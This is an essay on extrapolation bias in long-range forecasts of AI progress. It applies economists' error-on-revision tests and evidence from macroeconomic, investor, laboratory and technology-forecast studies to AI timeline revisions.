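# Extrapolation bias in long-range forecasts of AI progress

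## What extrapolation bias is and how to test for it

Extrapolation bias is the tendency to give recent trends more weight in a forecast than their past persistence justifies. A forecaster who sees an economy grow by 8% a year for three years, then predicts 8% for each of the next ten, is very likely showing this bias, because growth that fast seldom lasts. Economists look for the bias in forecasts of growth, inflation, interest rates and company profits. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) found that average forecasts for two or more years ahead overreact to news, while those for the current year underreact.

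The same worry applies to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). People forecast the scores that AI systems will reach next year and the year when AI will match humans across most mental work, a point usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, can be decades, while news arrives every few weeks with each new model.

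A typical case is the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly forecasts AI progress. In the three months before the update, the group had seen test results for new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6). The group forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date (the date by which he gives even odds) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

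In November 2026 the group changed its forecast again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group's main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

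In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some people were "taking this too far too fast", but he also thought that many of the changes were corrections that should have been made months earlier. The size of the move alone doesn't show whether it was too large. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's estimate, and a real surprise of that size justifies a large change in forecast.

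### Three claims that people often confuse

Forecasters who "got AI wrong" may have expected too much or too little progress all along. This is a level error, and the average miss measures it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give an example from their own work, AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 with many checkable predictions. Progress on the measurable ones ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the two later raised to about 75% as more data came in, so the scenario predicted too much progress for 2025. This grading can't show whether the scenario's writers react too much to news, because it compares only a single set of predictions with what happened.

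A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same thing. A forecaster over-revises by changing a forecast more than the news turns out to justify, and under-revises by changing it too little.

Extrapolation bias, finally, is about what goes into the forecast. Suppose a forecaster blends two rates of progress, one from the last year and one from the last decade:

expected rate = *w* × recent rate + (1 − *w*) × long-run rate

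Extrapolation bias means setting *w*, the weight on the recent rate, too high. The right value depends on how much of past speed-ups lasted. If a third of the gap between the recent and long-run rates remained during the forecast period in earlier episodes, *w* should be about a third. If speed-ups fade with time, *w* should be lower for a forecast of the next decade than for one of the next year.

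This choice matters a good deal for forecasts of AI dates. In the April update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of the METR time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, or 55 months at the old pace and 40 at the new one, so the shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by more than a year. The revision may be right, since trends sometimes do change, and in those cases it is a mistake to keep using the long-run rate.

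Extrapolation bias will usually produce over-revision, because forecasters with the bias change their forecasts too much whenever the recent trend changes. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) discusses several causes of over-revision, including neglect of the more distant past, which is close to extrapolation bias as defined here, and overconfidence in one's own information, which is a different bias. Over-revision is therefore evidence of extrapolation bias but doesn't prove it.

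### The error-on-revision test

The standard test for over-revision comes from the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who introduced it in 2015. It needs two forecasts of the same quantity, made at different times, and the outcome. The error is the outcome minus the latest forecast. The revision is the latest forecast minus the one before. Over many such cases the economist fits a line:

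error = *a* + *b* × revision

A forecaster knows her revision when she makes it, so if past revisions helped to predict her errors, she could have used them to make better forecasts. A forecaster who uses her information well should therefore have a *b* of zero. A negative *b* indicates over-revision, meaning that outcomes tend to fall below the forecast after an upward revision. A positive *b* indicates under-revision, meaning that outcomes tend to land beyond the forecast in the direction she was already moving. Leaving *a* aside, the best forecast would have moved by (1 + *b*) times the actual revision, so a *b* of −0.25 means that three-quarters of each move was warranted.

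A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers compare AI systems. If a forecaster raises her forecast of a 2026 benchmark score from 40 to 60, the revision is +20. If the score turns out to be 50, the error (outcome minus forecast) is −10, opposite in sign to the revision, and half of the revision was excessive. If the score turns out to be 80, the error is +20, and she should have raised her forecast by twice as much.

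Neither result alone proves much about her. A score of 50 might only mean that a company held back its best model until January, and a score of 80 might come from an invention that nobody could have foreseen. Every error partly reflects news that arrived after the forecast, and the effects of that news average out only over many cases. The cases also have to be reasonably independent. Twenty benchmark forecasts for the same year are affected by most of the same surprises, so they provide much less evidence than twenty independent cases would.

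With more than one case it becomes possible to separate level error from over-revision. Here is an invented forecaster with four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | Revision | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | +20 | 55 | +5 |
| B | 50 | 60 | +10 | 70 | +10 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 0 | 60 | +15 |
| D | 60 | 50 | −10 | 70 | +20 |

All four forecasts are too low, so this forecaster is too slow in level. The errors also shrink steadily as the revisions rise, and the fitted line has *a* = 15 and *b* = −0.5, which shows that he over-revises. Anyone looking at benchmark A alone would have told him to raise his forecast further. But he would have matched all four outcomes exactly by adding 15 points to every forecast and making only half of each revision. Mowshowitz's two remarks can both be true in the same way, since people may have forecast too low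 for a long time and still raise their forecasts too far after a striking report.

When the forecast is an arrival date, the signs of both the revision and the error are reversed. Good news about AI progress produces a negative revision because the date moves earlier, and a positive error means the event came later than forecast. Suppose a forecaster moves her date from 2034 to 2029 and the event happens in 2031. The revision is −5 and the error is +2. These have opposite signs, so a negative *b* still means over-revision. Pairing a revision in years with an error in test scores causes confusion.

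Halperin and Mazlish add the earlier forecast itself as a further variable:

error = *a* + *b* × revision + *c* × earlier forecast

A negative *c* means that unusually high forecasts turn out too high and unusually low ones too low, a pattern called over-extremity. It can occur without a recent revision, as when a forecaster adopted an extreme view years ago and kept it. The equation includes both variables because revisions and earlier forecasts are correlated, and leaving one out would distort the estimate for the other.

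A lasting error about the level of a series is one of several things that can make *b* misleading. Between 1981 and 2019, forecasters of American short-term interest rates kept predicting higher rates than occurred, and kept lowering their forecasts. This looks like under-revision, but Halperin and Mazlish point out that it can stem from a wrong starting belief about the normal level of rates. They correct for this by standardising each series, so that the test compares revisions and errors with what is usual for that country and forecast horizon. Similarly, AI forecasters who raise their expectations year after year and still predict too little progress may be reacting properly to each piece of news from a starting point that was much too low.

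Noise in the recorded forecasts biases the test in the other direction, toward finding overreaction. If a forecaster believes 50 but carelessly writes 55, the recorded revision is five points too high and the recorded error five points too low. Such slips create a negative link between revisions and errors even when nobody overreacts. Bordalo and colleagues guard against this by relating the revision for one date to the error for another, so that the same slip cannot affect both. The problem seems greater for AGI dates than for next quarter's inflation, since few people have a view of AGI precise enough that they would give the same year if asked twice.

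The result of the test can also depend on whether it uses individual or average forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues found that individual economic forecasters mostly over-revise, while the averages of the same forecasters mostly under-revise. They explain that each person reacts too strongly to his own information and not at all to what only the others know, so the average lags behind. A crowd's median AGI date could likewise change slowly while its members make large revisions. The estimate of *b* may also change over time. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, found that the coefficients for individual inflation forecasters were unstable over time, which is a reason not to rely heavily on an estimate from one short period of AI history.

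### Why AI forecasts are hard to score

The test needs outcomes, and for AGI there are none. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a track record in predicting it. Even its arrival would be of limited help, because every revision would be tested against the same single outcome. Lesser milestones come due sooner, but those that arrive early are scored first, so an early tally of arrival dates will contain too many forecasts whose dates were too late. Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this problem because they resolve whether or not the event happens.

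Forecasters also define AGI differently. Some mean AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do, and others mean AI that transforms the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from its effects on society. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Changing the definition between two forecasts distorts the error-on-revision test, because the change looks like a revision. The AI Futures Project's April dates were for an Automated Coder and its November dates were for a superhuman AI researcher, so subtracting one from the other would give a meaningless number.

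Few people have forecast the same thing repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects people who gave at least two dated AGI forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. Its author had to round the forecasts to four points in time and guess some of the ranges, and the same person often used different definitions on different occasions. Following individuals is still useful because a group's median can move when its membership changes, even if nobody revises their forecast.

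Forecasts can also affect outcomes. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the progress they predict. A forecast that at first looked like an overreaction could then turn out about right, partly because people believed it.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. The most direct is to run the test on short-range questions that have come due, such as what a benchmark score would be a year later. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on such questions does not guarantee good calibration on AGI. The economic evidence supports this warning. If short-range forecasts under-react while long-range ones over-react, then under-reaction in benchmark forecasts does not prove that forecasts of AGI dates under-react too.

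Repeated surveys cover longer horizons. When researchers answer the same question in successive years, their answers show how a whole field revises its forecasts, and the outcomes for some of the nearer milestones become known between surveys. However, the respondents change from one survey to the next, and with only a few surveys there are few revisions to study.

Researchers can also test for the bias without outcomes by comparing revisions with one another. If forecasters use news well, one revision should not predict the next. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that each was too small, and reversals suggest that each was too large, although a median date may drift somewhat even when the forecaster makes no mistake. In 2023 and 2024, most of the people in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* moved their dates earlier. Most of those who revised in 2025 moved them later,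 and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Over-revision would produce such reversals, but so would sensible responses to news that changed direction twice. Because these forecasters were all following the same news, the swings count as two or three independent observations at most.

Asset prices are a last substitute. If investors start to expect much faster growth, or a catastrophe, they have less reason to save for later, and long-term bond yields should rise. Prices are useful because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong, and because a researcher can check whether a jump after a model release later reverses. But bond yields also move with inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy, and expectations about AI may explain very little of the movement on any given day.

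## Economic forecasts in 89 countries

Economists, unlike AI forecasters, have a long record of long-range forecasts whose target dates have passed. Consensus Economics, a survey company, regularly polls forecasters at banks, consultancies and other firms. Halperin and Mazlish used its average forecasts for 89 countries, which for the largest economies go back to 1989. The company ran its long-range survey every April and October until 2014 and has run it quarterly since then. Each survey covers the current year, each of the next five years, and the average for years six to ten ahead.

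The two economists studied inflation and the growth of GDP, consumption and investment. They used World Bank figures for the outcomes and excluded those from 2020 onward because of the pandemic.

Inflation forecasts for Venezuela miss by far more than forecasts for Switzerland, so the results from simply pooling the two countries would almost entirely reflect Venezuela. Halperin and Mazlish therefore expressed each figure in standard deviations from what was normal for that country, variable and forecast horizon. They calculated these norms from earlier surveys only, since a forecaster in 1998 couldn't have known the average for 2015. Standardising this way also removes level error.

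They then related each error to the revision since the last survey and to the forecast in that survey. The last column of the table shows how far total squared error fell when they used the coefficients to correct later forecasts.

| Forecast horizon | Coefficient on revision | Coefficient on earlier forecast | Fall in squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | +0.16 | −0.06 | 2.1% |
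| 1 year | +0.04 | −0.10 | 11.0% |
| 2 years | −0.06 | −0.13 | 17.8% |
| 3 years | −0.06 | −0.14 | 16.1% |
| 4 years | −0.08 | −0.17 | 16.0% |
| 5 years | −0.10 | −0.17 | 16.1% |
| 6 to 10 years | −0.21 | −0.44 | 22.4% |

When forecasters raise their forecast for the current year by one standard deviation, the outcome tends to exceed the new forecast by 0.16 standard deviations, so the revision is typically too small. For one year ahead, the coefficient is too small to distinguish from zero. From two years ahead onward it is negative, which means that revisions tend to be too large. For years six to ten, an upward revision of one standard deviation leaves the forecast 0.21 standard deviations too high. This doesn't mean that 21% of each revision was excessive, because errors and revisions have different standard deviations.

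The coefficients on the earlier forecast are negative at every horizon, including the current year, for which forecasters revise too little. Forecasters who respond slowly to this month's news can still hold a view that is too far from a country's normal record. For years six to ten, holding the revision constant, an earlier forecast one standard deviation above normal is associated with a new forecast that is 0.44 standard deviations too high.

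The pattern appears for all four variables, in both rich and emerging economies, and in both halves of the sample. It remains when the economists drop every forecast that spans the 2008 financial crisis, which cuts the six-to-ten-year sample from about 3,200 cases to 793. Still, the number of cases overstates the independent evidence. A forecast made in 2004 covers 2010 to 2014 and one made in 2005 covers 2011 to 2015, so the two share four years of outcomes. The outcomes run from 1995 to 2019 at most, so they include only five separate five-year periods. Having many countries adds independent evidence, although recessions often hit them together.

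Biases that economists find in old data may also be unstable. Kenneth Eva and Fabian Winkler argued in 2023 that correcting for a real bias should improve forecasts outside the data used to find it. According to Halperin and Mazlish, Eva and Winkler found that such corrections did not consistently improve American forecasts for up to a year ahead. Halperin and Mazlish repeated the exercise with their own data, estimating the coefficients at each survey date from earlier data and using them to adjust the next forecasts. The corrections reduced squared error by about 2% for the current year, which is close to Eva and Winkler's result. For years six to ten they reduced it by 22%, which makes the typical miss about 12% smaller, and the improvement stayed at or above 20% throughout the test.

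Much of that gain probably comes from correcting over-extremity, since the coefficient on the earlier forecast is about twice the coefficient on the revision. The correction pulls unusual forecasts back toward the country's normal level. It also discounts the newest revision, but that may account for less of the gain.

### Evidence from other forecasters, investors and a laboratory

*The Volatility of Inflation Expectations and Interest Rates* (Bonaglia, d'Arienzo and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in inflation forecasts for 18 advanced economies. It used the same company's surveys, so it is more a closer look at overlapping data than an independent confirmation. But it left the forecasts in percentage points, which makes the size of the bias easier to see. When forecasters expected inflation two years ahead to be a point higher than usual for the country, it turned out on average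 no higher than usual. At five years, high forecasts preceded lower inflation than usual.

The same study also tests extrapolation bias more directly by relating forecast errors to recent inflation. For each extra point of average inflation over the previous two years, forecasts for the next year were about 0.2 points too high and forecasts for five years ahead about 0.6 points too high. The result for revisions is less robust. When Bonaglia and colleagues left the earlier forecast out of the equation, the long-range coefficients on revisions were still negative but no longer statistically significant.

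*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Aktuğ and Rezghi, 2025) found overreaction to news in the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for over 150 countries. *Cross-Country Inflation Expectations* (Smith, 2026), however, found both overreaction and underreaction in average inflation forecasts for 46 countries.

Investors have extrapolated on a larger scale. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys of what private investors, finance chiefs and investment newsletters expected from the American stock market between 1963 and 2011. Expectations were high when shares had just risen. Greenwood and Shleifer estimate that the yearly return expected by investors in the Gallup poll peaked at about 14% in January 2000, shortly before technology shares collapsed, and reached its low of about 4% in February 2009, just before the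 market began to recover. Investors also put more money into share funds when they said they were optimistic, so their answers reflected real beliefs. *The Return of Survey Expectations* (Shleifer, 2019) concludes that investors expected more of the same after high returns, while the returns that followed were "if anything, on average low".

Most of these surveys asked about the next year or less, a range at which forecasters of GDP and inflation tend to react too little. The difference probably arises because stock returns hardly persist from one year to the next, so almost any extrapolation of them is too much, while a strong first quarter is good evidence of strong GDP growth for the whole year. The risk of extrapolating too much therefore depends on how long a trend of that kind normally lasts, as well as on the forecast horizon.

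Professional analysts make a similar mistake about company profits. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) combined analysts' forecasts of profit growth over the next three to five years for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. After an upward revision of typical size, profit growth over the following five years fell short of the forecast by about half a standard deviation more than it otherwise would have. The bias also appears when individual companies are compared within the same year, so the internet bubble probably isn't the whole explanation. For profits only a few quarters away, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and co-authors found in 2019 that analysts under-react instead.

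Surveys leave two things uncertain: what the forecasters knew, and how the series they were forecasting really behaves. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, removed both uncertainties by inventing the series themselves. Each new value followed a simple rule:

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

The persistence of the series, ρ (rho), is the share of today's value that carries over to the next step. In the main experiment, 207 people recruited online each saw 40 past values and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds. More accurate forecasts earned higher pay.

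When ρ is 0, nothing carries over, so the best forecast is always the average. But participants raised their next-step forecast by 0.45 points for each one-point increase in the latest value. When ρ was 0.6, they raised it by 0.85 points. When ρ was 1, which makes every shock permanent (a random walk), they raised it by 0.99 points, almost exactly the right amount. Overreaction was thus strongest for series that quickly return to their average.

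In further experiments, participants also forecast five and ten steps ahead, and they overreacted more at those distances. Statistical training made little difference. Afrouzi and colleagues told some engineering and computer science students at MIT what form the rule took, and these students erred as much as those who had not been told. Directing attention to older information worked better. When the researchers drew a red line at the true average, or had participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier before answering, the overreaction in next-step forecasts fell by about two-thirds.

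### Why the bias might grow with forecast horizon

Several kinds of mistake could produce overreaction, and they have different consequences for distant forecasts. Suppose growth has been at its normal rate and then rises by one percentage point, and that 60% of any departure from the normal rate remains from each year to the next. A good forecaster raises next year's forecast by 0.60 points, the following year's by 0.36, and the forecast for ten years ahead by less than 0.01.

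The simplest mistake is to misjudge how long a surprise lasts. A forecaster who believes that 80% of a one-point surprise survives each year raises next year's forecast by 0.80 points, which is 0.20 too much. The excess grows for a few years but has largely faded by year ten, because even this forecaster expects most of the surprise to be gone by then.

Diagnostic expectations are a second possibility. In this theory, people give too much weight to outcomes that the news has just made more likely. Shleifer explains it with companies whose profits have grown very fast. Such companies really do include more "future Googles" than others, so analysts are right to raise their forecasts, but they then forecast as if there were more Googles than there are. Formally, the forecaster makes the correct revision and adds a fixed share of it, θ (theta):

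forecast = correct forecast + θ × correct revision

If θ is one-third, every revision is a third larger than it should be, whatever the forecast horizon. The correct revision to a ten-year-ahead forecast is close to zero, so the excess is also close to zero.

Afrouzi and colleagues trace the error to the forecaster's belief about the long-run average. A forecast for *h* years ahead combines the latest value with that average:

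forecast = ρ^*h* × latest value + (1 − ρ^*h*) × estimated long-run average

As *h* grows, the first weight shrinks toward zero and the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimated average. The latest value comes to mind immediately, but recalling and weighing older values takes effort, so forecasters start from the latest value when they estimate the average and stop adjusting too soon. In the table below, the estimated average rises by half a point for each point of surprise. All figures are in percentage points and assume a persistence of 0.6.

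| Forecast horizon | Correct revision | Excess if persistence is misjudged | Excess under diagnostic expectations | Excess if the long-run average is misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 5 years | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 10 years | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The three mistakes look identical one year ahead. Only a misjudged long-run average produces an excess that keeps growing, and Halperin and Mazlish think this explanation best fits their results. They note that diagnostic expectations could also fit if people applied them to the long-run average itself. A misjudged long-run average also accounts for the random walk, because when ρ is 1 the long-run average has zero weight and a wrong belief about it doesn't affect the forecast.

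Memory may explain the mistaken belief. In the model of Bonaglia and colleagues, a forecaster who sees inflation of 3% too readily recalls other periods of about 3% and what followed them. These memories pull the forecast toward the current rate. Memories of the most common experience, such as many years of 2% inflation, pull it back toward the average. Together, the two effects can produce a small underreaction in near forecasts and a large overreaction in distant ones.

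None of the three mistakes in the table would make forecasters revise their current-year forecasts too little. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, which might help explain it. A good first quarter is strong evidence about this year's growth and very weak evidence about growth in eight years. Someone who treats it as moderately informative about both will revise the near forecast too little and the distant one too much. Halperin and Mazlish call this connection promising, but they did not test it.

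### Objections

Tim de Silva and David Thesmar showed in 2024 that random noise biases the coefficient on revisions downward if distant forecasts are noisier than near ones. This could produce the pattern in the 89 countries even if nobody overreacted. Halperin and Mazlish reply that forecasters in their data disagree no more about distant years than about near ones, and if anything less. That is evidence against the noise explanation, but disagreement is an imperfect measure of noise, since forecasters who all copy the same careless figure would agree perfectly. The 22% gain from correcting the forecasts doesn't rule out noise either, because pulling noisy forecasts toward a normal level would also improve them.

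The results on past inflation are a better answer. Bonaglia and colleagues found that inflation in the previous two years predicts the errors, and more strongly for distant years. A slip in recording a forecast cannot change what past inflation was. They add that averaging over many forecasters removes most individual slips. Noise may make the bias look larger in some of these studies, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

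Halperin and Mazlish had only average forecasts, which can lag behind the news because different forecasters have different information. This lag may partly explain why forecasts for the current year were revised too little. It cannot explain the overreaction in the long-range forecasts, because it pushes the average toward underreaction. Bordalo and colleagues point out that, for this reason, overreaction in their average profit forecasts is strong evidence that forecasters overreact.

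Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, combine the two effects. They found that after the main shocks behind booms and recessions, expectations react too little at first and overshoot later. In their theory, scattered information causes the slow start and over-extrapolation causes the overshooting. The delay is the time since the shock, not the forecast horizon. A forecast for next year can overshoot if enough time has passed since the news, and a ten-year forecast can lag in the first weeks.

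Some evidence points in the opposite direction. In 1989 Kenneth Froot and Takatoshi Ito compared short-range and long-range exchange-rate forecasts from the same surveys. If a forecaster's views are consistent, repeating the short-range forecast step by step should lead to the long-range one. Froot and Ito found that after a currency rose, the repeated short-range forecasts led to a higher value than the direct long-range forecast, so the short-range forecasts overreacted relative to the long-range ones. Their test compares forecasts with each other and not with outcomes, so both kinds could still have overreacted. The long-range forecasts may have been steadier because forecasters had a firm idea of a currency's normal value.

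It is also uncertain how carefully forecasters predict distant years. Halperin and Mazlish found that revisions to short-range growth forecasts are associated with investment booms and later slumps, while revisions to forecasts for years six to ten have almost no such association. Perhaps forecasters put less effort into the distant figures because little depends on them.

### What the pattern predicts for AI forecasts

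Suppose a new AI model does much better than forecasters expected. If they behave like the economic forecasters, they will raise their predictions for this year's benchmark scores too little and keep raising them as more results arrive. They will also bring their AGI dates forward too far and later move them partway back.

Researchers can look for that second movement before AGI arrives. In the economic data, unusually high forecasts for the current year tend to be revised up further, while unusually high forecasts for two or more years ahead tend to be revised down. If AGI forecasts follow the long-range pattern, a date that is unusually early for a given forecaster should tend to move later at the next update, and an unusually late date should tend to move earlier. A string of disappointing models would then produce dates that are too late, so the economic pattern is no reason to think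 that AGI dates are too early in general.

The laboratory results suggest a further test. If the cause is a mistaken belief about the long-run average, forecasters who review a trend's full history before answering should react less to its latest point. An experimenter could randomly assign AI forecasters to see either the full history or only the last year.

An important weakness of the analogy is that growth and inflation usually return toward an average, so a forecaster who ignores a boom will often be about right ten years later. AI capability, by contrast, has kept rising. But GDP also rises in most years, and the economic forecasts are of its growth rate, so the closest counterpart in AI is the pace of progress, such as how long METR's time horizon takes to double.

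Nobody knows whether that pace returns to an average. If it does, forecasters who treat a fast year as the new normal will make the same mistake as those who expect an economic boom to last. If changes of pace are permanent, the pace behaves like the random walk in the laboratory, and the latest pace is the best guide to the next decade. If AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, even a forecast based on the latest pace will underestimate progress, and one that allows for a return to the average will underestimate it more.

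AI forecasters also have less historical data. After seeing 40 values, a participant in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment had enough data to estimate the rule fairly well. With only a few years of comparable measurements, even an ideal forecaster would revise her estimate of the normal pace considerably after a new result. Some revisions that look excessive by economic standards may therefore be justified.

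Arrival dates make the comparison harder still, because the same change of pace moves a distant date much further than a near one. If a forecaster shortens a doubling time from six months to five, her date for a milestone two doublings away moves two months earlier, and her date for one twenty doublings away moves twenty months earlier.

The size of the economic coefficients cannot be applied to AI forecasts. Halperin and Mazlish needed at least five earlier forecasts in a series to determine what was normal for it, and few people have forecast the date of AGI five times using the same definition.

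## Technology forecasts and early AI predictions that have come due

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The list included the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, mining with nuclear explosives, and human hibernation lasting months or years. The deadline for all 100 has passed, unlike the deadlines for forecasts of AGI.

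Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45% met this standard. Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for individual forecasts, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. They also gave odds of up to five in six for a shorter list of "less likely" innovations. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy infers from those odds that they thought each of the 100 was more than 83% likely. If so, they were badly overconfident and expected far too much progress.

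About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to a steady trend of falling costs and rising capability in computing, which was already established by 1967 and continued afterward. The economist John Kay had argued in *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone projecting the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and underestimated it only in electronics. For example, jet engines nearly doubled the cruising speed of airliners around 1960, but airliners fly no faster today.

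Extrapolation therefore worked only where the trend lasted. It can't explain every miss on the list, because in 1967 there was no trend in human hibernation to extrapolate.

### Larger collections of old forecasts

Three later studies scored forecasts from many sources. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered about 300 technology forecasts. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins, a coauthor of that study, to examine forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The resulting *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) drew on 16 reports about technology, population, the economy, energy and other subjects. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covered 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, made in the 1990s by five writers, one of them a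 novelist.

| Study | Sample | What counted as success | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Average expert rating of "okay" or better | About 45% | Too much progress expected |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond | Early and late equally common |
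| Mullins | 423 forecasts, at least 10 years ahead | Same 30% rule | 36% | Early and late equally common |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast for 2020 | Experts' score from 0 to 1 for whether a working system existed | Average of 0.76 | Mostly too much progress, but the study couldn't detect technologies that nobody had forecast |

These results are not directly comparable because the scoring rules differ so much. Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. Mullins found similar success rates at ten years (34%), at 11 to 20 years (33%) and beyond 20 years (37%). Because the permitted miss grows with the forecast horizon, similar success rates mean that the typical miss in years grew too. Kott and Perconti were more lenient, counting a military technology as a success if any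 country had a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental deployment by 2020, even if it had appeared ten years earlier.

The choice of documents also affects the measured success rate. Using the same rule for technology forecasts about ten or more years ahead, the same firm reported that 14% succeeded in the earlier study and 37% in the later one. Within the later sample, 68% of the forecasts in a NASA report on space succeeded, compared with 16% of those in a 1964 RAND study that mostly collected expert opinion.

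Mullins found that forecasts were as often too early as too late, but this finding covers only events that have happened, because an analyst can't calculate a timing error for the others. Of the 423 forecast events, 187 had not happened. This omission can be misleading, especially for the forecasts from expert opinion, nearly all of which came from the RAND study. Events in that group that did occur came six years earlier than forecast on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. But more than fifty years after the forecasts, only 19 of the group's 58 events had occurred. Some of the apparent caution may also come from wording, since a few of the things the RAND experts forecast, such as a light rocket weapon for infantry, seem to have existed before 1964.

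In their score, Kott and Perconti counted forecast technologies that failed to appear but not technologies that appeared without being forecast, though they consider both errors equally serious. They also removed conditions from the original forecasts, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".

Forecasts about digital technology did better than others across different samples and scoring rules. Kott and Perconti's experts gave forecasts about sensing, communications and computing an average score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. This supports Albright's view that digital technology was easier to forecast, though none of these studies tested whether steady trends were the reason.

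In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 49% of the time, those from formal models 38%, and those from expert opinion 17%. If extrapolation were the main source of error in long-range forecasting, trend analysis should have done worse than the alternatives. However, the trend analyses came from only three reports, on space, farming and city populations, and some of those subjects may be easier to forecast. Mullins's results also conflict with those of Fye and colleagues, who concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, two-thirds of the events in the trend forecasts had happened, twice the share for expert opinion.

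### How much such records reveal about skill

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasting exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One, from 1964, was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but readers today can't tell how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise, but nobody kept the data needed to check them. Few come with probabilities, so a 50% success rate could mean that the forecasters were well calibrated, if they felt 50% sure, or overconfident, if they felt 95% sure.

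Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are, so a forecaster who sticks to safe ones will score well. The usual remedy is to compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a straight extrapolation made at the same time, but this is rarely possible with the old exercises. Mullins did calculate that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser found that baseline unconvincing. In his essay's footnotes, he adds that Mullins's study treated every forecast as a claim about timing, which produced some odd results, and that nobody should draw major conclusions from it.

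The same footnotes contain a little evidence on how skill declines as forecasts reach further ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments on world events, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, the people with outstanding records in such tournaments, did clearly better than chance a year before closing, and about as well as they did four months before. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but the tournaments' questions didn't extend far enough ahead to test this.

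These collections are also poorly suited to studying extrapolation bias. They contain only one forecast of each event, so they measure level error but can't show over-revision. They include little information about the recent trends forecasters knew of, which makes it hard to judge whether forecasters relied on those trends too much.

### Why errors grow with the forecast horizon

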